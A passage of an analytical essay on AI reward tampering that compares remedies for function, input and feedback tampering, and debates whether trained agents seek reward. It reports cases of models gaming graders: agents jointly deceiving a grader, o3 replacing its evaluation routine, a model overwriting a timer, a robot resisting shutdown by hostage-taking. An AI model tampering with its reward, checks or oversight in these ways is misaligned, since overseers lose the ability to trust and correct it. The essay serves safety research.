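| Belief-based reward | No: the agent can replace the function that reads its beliefs | No: false feedback can retrain that function | Yes, if the beliefs are accurate and the function reads them correctly |
| A person who keeps correcting the reward model | No: her corrections don't reach an overwritten score | No: her corrections create this route | Partly: she can mark down the fakes she notices |
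| Slower learning from feedback | No effect | Partly: false feedback takes longer to work | Harmful: fakes earn reward for longer |
| Isolation and encryption | Partly: they protect code and memory until the agent breaks in | Partly: they protect the records but not the person | Partly: they protect files and cables but not the view in front of a lens |

### Penalties that end with the old function

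A reward function that scores the robot's whole history could recognize the step at which the robot began to edit the function. But Everitt and Hutter point out in their 2021 version that the original function can't punish the robot once a new one has replaced it. They made the same point in 2018 about a reward model that has learned from decoupled feedback that tampering is bad. The hacked reward overrides any punishment the model would have given.

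The robot in the earlier example has 50 steps left and earns 0.2 per step. Suppose its reward function subtracts 1,000 at every step on which the function differs from the original. If the robot installs a new function before the next reward arrives, the new function gives it 1 at each of the 50 steps and never subtracts the 1,000.

A penalty for preparing to tamper can work better, because the old function is still in place then. If the robot needs three steps to break in, and the old function gives it $-p$ at each, tampering earns $47 - 3p$ in total, compared with 10 for honest work. A penalty above about 12.3 per step would deter the robot. This works only if the old function can detect the break-in and the new one can't return more than 1, since an agent that could give itself a reward of a million would accept the penalty.

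Penalties count in full if the agent scores the future with its present reward function, because that function also scores the steps after the edit. For this reason, all the designs that Everitt and Hutter recommended in 2018 start with current-reward-function optimization. Without it, the agent has an incentive to hijack the signal that the reward model sends, and protecting the feedback is useless. However, penalties that count in full may also give the agent a reason to resist corrections.

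### False inputs to a protected function

An agent that maximizes the reward it receives can interfere with the observation, the reward function or the reward signal. Current-reward-function optimization, in which the agent evaluates futures with its present reward function, removes the incentive to interfere with the function and the signal, but not with the observation. Everitt and Hutter prove that for a standard agent, any future in which every reward is 1 is optimal, however the agent brings it about. For an agent that uses its present function, such a future is optimal only if that function also gives it the maximum reward. But if the function counts diamonds in a camera image, it will give a high reward to a future full of diamond pictures.

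The fix for the reward function isn't easy to apply to the camera. A designer can give the agent a copy of the current reward function and let it score any image. But the process that turns the world into an image takes the world itself as input, and Everitt and Hutter note that it is much harder to query. The agent can only estimate how a given state of the table would look to an untouched camera, so belief-based reward needs an accurate predictive model.

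The present function may also score tampering highly in its own right. A commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* imagines an agent whose values start out as those of GPT-3, an early large language model. Such an agent might give a high score to typing a command that will make it feel amazingly good, so judging plans by its present values would lead it to tamper.

In 2018, Everitt and Hutter also considered an agent that builds itself a second set of sensors and limbs. It could use these to do as it liked in the world and to stage perfect scenes for its original camera. They propose *action-observation grounding*, in which the agent searches only for ways to turn its original observations into its original actions, so it never considers plans that rely on additional sensors or limbs. Their idealized agents are grounded by definition, but they leave open how to ensure this in practical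 ones. Grounding also doesn't stop a robot from taping a picture to its camera lens with the arm it already has.

### Corrections and the speed of learning

A person who corrects the reward model can make faked scenes less rewarding. But Everitt and Hutter note that once the agent controls the channel that carries her feedback, she can effectively no longer correct the model. They anticipate the objection that an agent able to corrupt its camera could corrupt the feedback just as easily, and reply that it may have no reason to if its designers have also used a remedy such as counterfactual reward. Her corrections are therefore a good defense against false inputs only if something else protects her feedback.

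Designers might try to protect it by making the reward model learn slowly. Suppose each rating moves the model's score for a scene a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the rating. If a faked scene starts with a score of 1 and an honest person rates it 0 at every step, the agent collects

$$1 + (1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

before the score fades away. If a worthless scene starts at 0 and the agent submits false ratings of 1, the score after $n$ ratings is $1-(1-\alpha)^n$. The table compares two speeds:

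| $\alpha$ | False ratings needed to raise a worthless scene above 0.5 | Total reward from one faked scene |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 100 |

If the reward model learns ten times more slowly, it becomes about ten times harder to corrupt with false ratings, but an agent that fakes the scene collects ten times as much reward. The better speed depends on which kind of tampering is easier for the agent. Designers could limit both kinds if they could verify where ratings came from, because the model could then learn quickly from verified ratings and slowly from the rest. But verification doesn't help if the agent has misled or threatened the person who gives the ratings.

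The person's protection may also weaken over time. Everitt and Hutter expect a self-improving agent to make itself more intelligent but not its reward model, so it may become better at inventing fakes than the model is at recognizing them. Designers could upgrade the model, but a TI-considering agent would usually resist because the upgrade would change its goals.

### Yampolskiy's remedies by route

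Yampolskiy collected the remedies that other writers had proposed by 2014. Apart from the claim that rational agents will refuse to wirehead, they address these routes:

| Remedy | Idea | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessible function | Hide, encrypt or hardwire the reward function | Function |
| Resetting | Restore the original function after a short time | Function |
| Revulsion | Give the agent an aversion to modifying its function | Function |
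| Indifference | Adjust the reward so that the agent gains nothing from a change to its function | Function |
| External controls | Use rules, surveillance or other machines to police the agent | Any route that others can detect |
| Competition | Let agents that wirehead lose out to those that don't | Any route that makes an agent less competitive |
| Learned reward | Let the agent learn which of many utility functions is right | Gaming |
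| Reward tied to the world | Define the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world | Input |

Half of these fixes concern changes to the reward function, and only the last specifically addresses false inputs. None protects the feedback used to train a reward model, although learning the reward makes that protection necessary.

Of the first four fixes, making the function inaccessible is the most practical. Lenat did this for Eurisko, and Yampolskiy notes that people and animals have little direct access to their own neural reward systems. But he doubts that it would hold against a superintelligence, and he points out that an agent may be less capable without access to its function. Resetting the function is a weaker fix because the agent can repeat its edits.

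He thinks revulsion has much the same shortcomings as an inaccessible function, but the two can fail for different reasons. An inaccessible function stays protected only until the agent can break in, whereas revulsion fails if the agent stops feeling it. If the revulsion is just a penalty in the reward function, replacing the function removes it.

Indifference is more promising than Yampolskiy allows. He objects that an agent could get around it indirectly or through a third party. His objection holds if the adjustment covers only one way of changing the reward function. But an agent that is indifferent to the change itself, like a TI-ignoring agent, has no reason to get someone else to make it. A larger gap is that such an agent may still tamper with its observations, for example by taping a picture to its camera lens.

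Law, religion and counseling restrain human forms of wireheading such as drug abuse. Yampolskiy doubts that rules would work as well on machines, but suggests that in a network of connected minds, the ones that receive no extra reward could detect and correct the ones that do. This works only if the monitors gain nothing from the tampering. In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents working on the same kind of task helped one another try to deceive the grader.

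Competition would remove agents that stop doing anything useful, though Yampolskiy concedes that a superintelligence may have no rivals. Competition would not remove an agent like Cohen's, which gathers resources to protect its reward and could be a formidable competitor. It may even favor tampering if developers use scores to decide which models to keep.

Learned reward can correct a badly chosen goal, but Yampolskiy warns that the agent may learn to value the wrong thing. Hibbard proposed tying reward to the world, the forerunner of belief-based reward. This addresses a route that the other specific remedies miss, but it was the least developed of them in 2014, when Yampolskiy wrote that it was not obvious how to achieve it.

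### Isolation and encryption

Isolation is the only defense that designers can apply to some part of every route. They can store the reward function where the agent can't write to it, sign feedback so that nobody can forge it, and enclose the cables that run from the sensors. None of these measures requires a theory of what the agent wants. Isolation also works against outsiders, whom redesigning the agent's incentives would not stop. Yampolskiy mentions one such threat to reward functions, an enemy who reprograms a military robot.

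Some parts of the reward process, such as cameras and people, have to stay exposed, so encryption doesn't stop the robot that holds its owner's vinyl records hostage. Switching the robot off would also put the records at risk, because it breaks records if anyone comes too close or its charging outlet loses power.

Everitt and Hutter argue that isolation will weaken as agents become more capable. Any nontrivial real-world task needs a complicated mechanism to determine whether the agent has completed it, and the agent may be able to influence that mechanism. Designers can isolate or encrypt the mechanism, but a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses.

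The number of weak points matters because the agent needs to find only one. Suppose the mechanism has 20 weak points and an agent has a 99 percent chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The agent then has about an 82 percent chance of missing them all. If a more capable agent has a 90 percent chance of missing each one, its chance of missing them all is about 12 percent.

This is a good argument against relying on isolation forever, but it doesn't show that every defense will fail. Designers may have more capable tools too, and they can sometimes make the mechanism smaller. For example, a program that checks formal proofs has far fewer weak points than a process that judges whether a city is well run. Isolation is still useful when an incentive-based design rests on a false assumption. The two approaches conflict mainly over corrections, since the agent might use any channel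 that lets the designers update the reward function.

### The combined agent

Everitt and Hutter end their 2021 paper with an appendix that combines the remedies for function and input tampering. The agent is TI-ignoring, uses its current reward function, and bases its reward on beliefs. At time $k$, it scores an imagined later time $t$ by

$$R_t^k = R\big(B_t^k;\, \Theta_k\big),$$

where $B_t^k$ is the belief that its *present* predictive model would form at time $t$, and $\Theta_k$ is its *present* reward function.

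Suppose the tabletop robot considers tampering. Taping a picture to the lens wouldn't raise its score, because its present model predicts that it would know the diamond hadn't moved, so $B_t^k$ would still put the diamond outside the goal area. Editing the counting program or submitting false feedback would change only later reward functions, and the score uses $\Theta_k$. Editing its predictive model wouldn't help, because the score uses beliefs formed by the present one. Writing a large number into the reward memory wouldn't help either, because the robot computes the score of an imagined future itself.

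The appendix also gives formulas for how each variable depends on the others. In these formulas, the agent's actions can change its observations and its predictive model, but the next reward function depends only on the previous one and the intended one. In the main part of the paper, the agent's actions can influence the reward function too. This difference doesn't weaken the argument, because the score doesn't depend on later reward functions.

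The argument does rely on several assumptions:

- The reward function and the predictive model affect the world only through the agent's actions.
- The reward function scores what the agent believes about the world, regardless of which function is in place.
- The beliefs contain information about progress on the task, and the reward function interprets them correctly.
- Time passes in distinct steps, and the agent's actions and observations go through well-defined channels.

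The design also has the usual weakness of a TI-ignoring agent, which has no reason to look for the user. Everitt and Hutter give equations for such agents and say that turning these into practical algorithms is an important next step.

Another suggested design allows for later corrections. The agent uses counterfactual reward or learns the intended reward directly, but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can install a process that always returns the current reward function. The agent then becomes an ordinary TI-ignoring agent, which she can correct in the usual way.

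Even with all these remedies combined, the designer still has to work out what to reward. If an agent with all of them drove the boat in CoastRunners and its reward function counted targets, it would still circle in the lagoon. It would correctly believe that it was hitting targets, and it would leave the scoring program alone. Everitt and Hutter say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function, and they don't address harmful side effects either.

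### The objection that trained agents don't seek reward

The incentive-based fixes assume that an agent chooses its actions because they lead to reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training mostly doesn't produce such agents. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations need not be about reward.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button when it puts trash in a can. The robot's network was processing trash and cans when the reward arrived, so training strengthens its tendency to recognize trash and put it away. The robot may later learn that the button changes its behavior, but training has never rewarded it for trying to get the button pressed. It can also predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and neglects trash. Turner expects it to leave the button alone, much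 as Omohundro's chess machine leaves its counter alone.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He limits his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment, and accepts that AIXI would wirehead because its designers define it as a reward maximizer. He also considers the objection that training selects for high reward. But if the robot gets reward exactly when it puts trash away, training selects just as strongly for putting trash away. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few people make that their main goal.

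The reply about selection works only while reward matches success at the task. When a grader is faulty, a model that works out what the grader will accept earns more than one that does the task as intended. *Physics of RL* argues that training always favors reasoning aimed at reward, so whether a reward-seeker emerges depends on the starting model and the details of training. A robot that starts with no idea of reward may never begin to reason about how to get it.

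Language models do start with the idea, because they have read about it. In a follow-up essay, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner concedes that he had overlooked this and now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude toward modifying its own reward function. Claude modified it in only 8 of about 33,000 trials, but that version of Claude is much older than the agents of July 2026.

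The best evidence on the other side comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the study that found o3 favoring its grader over people. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so at an early and a late stage of its original training, after reading invented documents that made opposite claims about the grader:

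| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the model's behavior depended much more on what it believed about the grader. Its preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little in 14 coding tests. These versions of o3 had received no safety training.

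This contradicts the idea that reward shapes a model without the model ever taking the grader into account. But it doesn't show that o3 is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because breaking the promise both completed the task and pleased the grader. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, but the model saw that the grader rewarded even ones and gave an even one. Højmark and colleagues selected that example to illustrate the behavior, so it doesn't show how often the behavior occurs. Their test also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal.

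A middle position fits the evidence better than either extreme. A commenter on Turner's follow-up thinks that models like o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense that can include tampering with test code, but wouldn't overwrite their reward even if they could. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself.

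If Turner is right, the incentive-based fixes lose much of their purpose. A designer can't make an agent score futures with its current reward function if the trained agent doesn't score futures by reward. The division into routes is still useful, because it depends on which part of the process the agent changes, not on why. For example, o3 replaced the routine that evaluated its solutions. That is reward function tampering whether the aim was reward, a passing result or something else, although Turner describes the reward hacking seen so far as almost entirely gaming.

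Another commenter on the follow-up recommends asking where in the causal chain an agent intervenes. In the example, a model that had to make a program run fast overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The commenter counts the timer as an input, like a camera. Developers can then protect the timer without first working out why the model overwrote it. They have good reason to do so before training, because a successful trick earns reward and becomes more likely to recur, whatever led to it.

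In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that the trash robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values. Designing the robot to gain no reward from seizing the button would not remove that motive, but isolating the button from the robot would still help.
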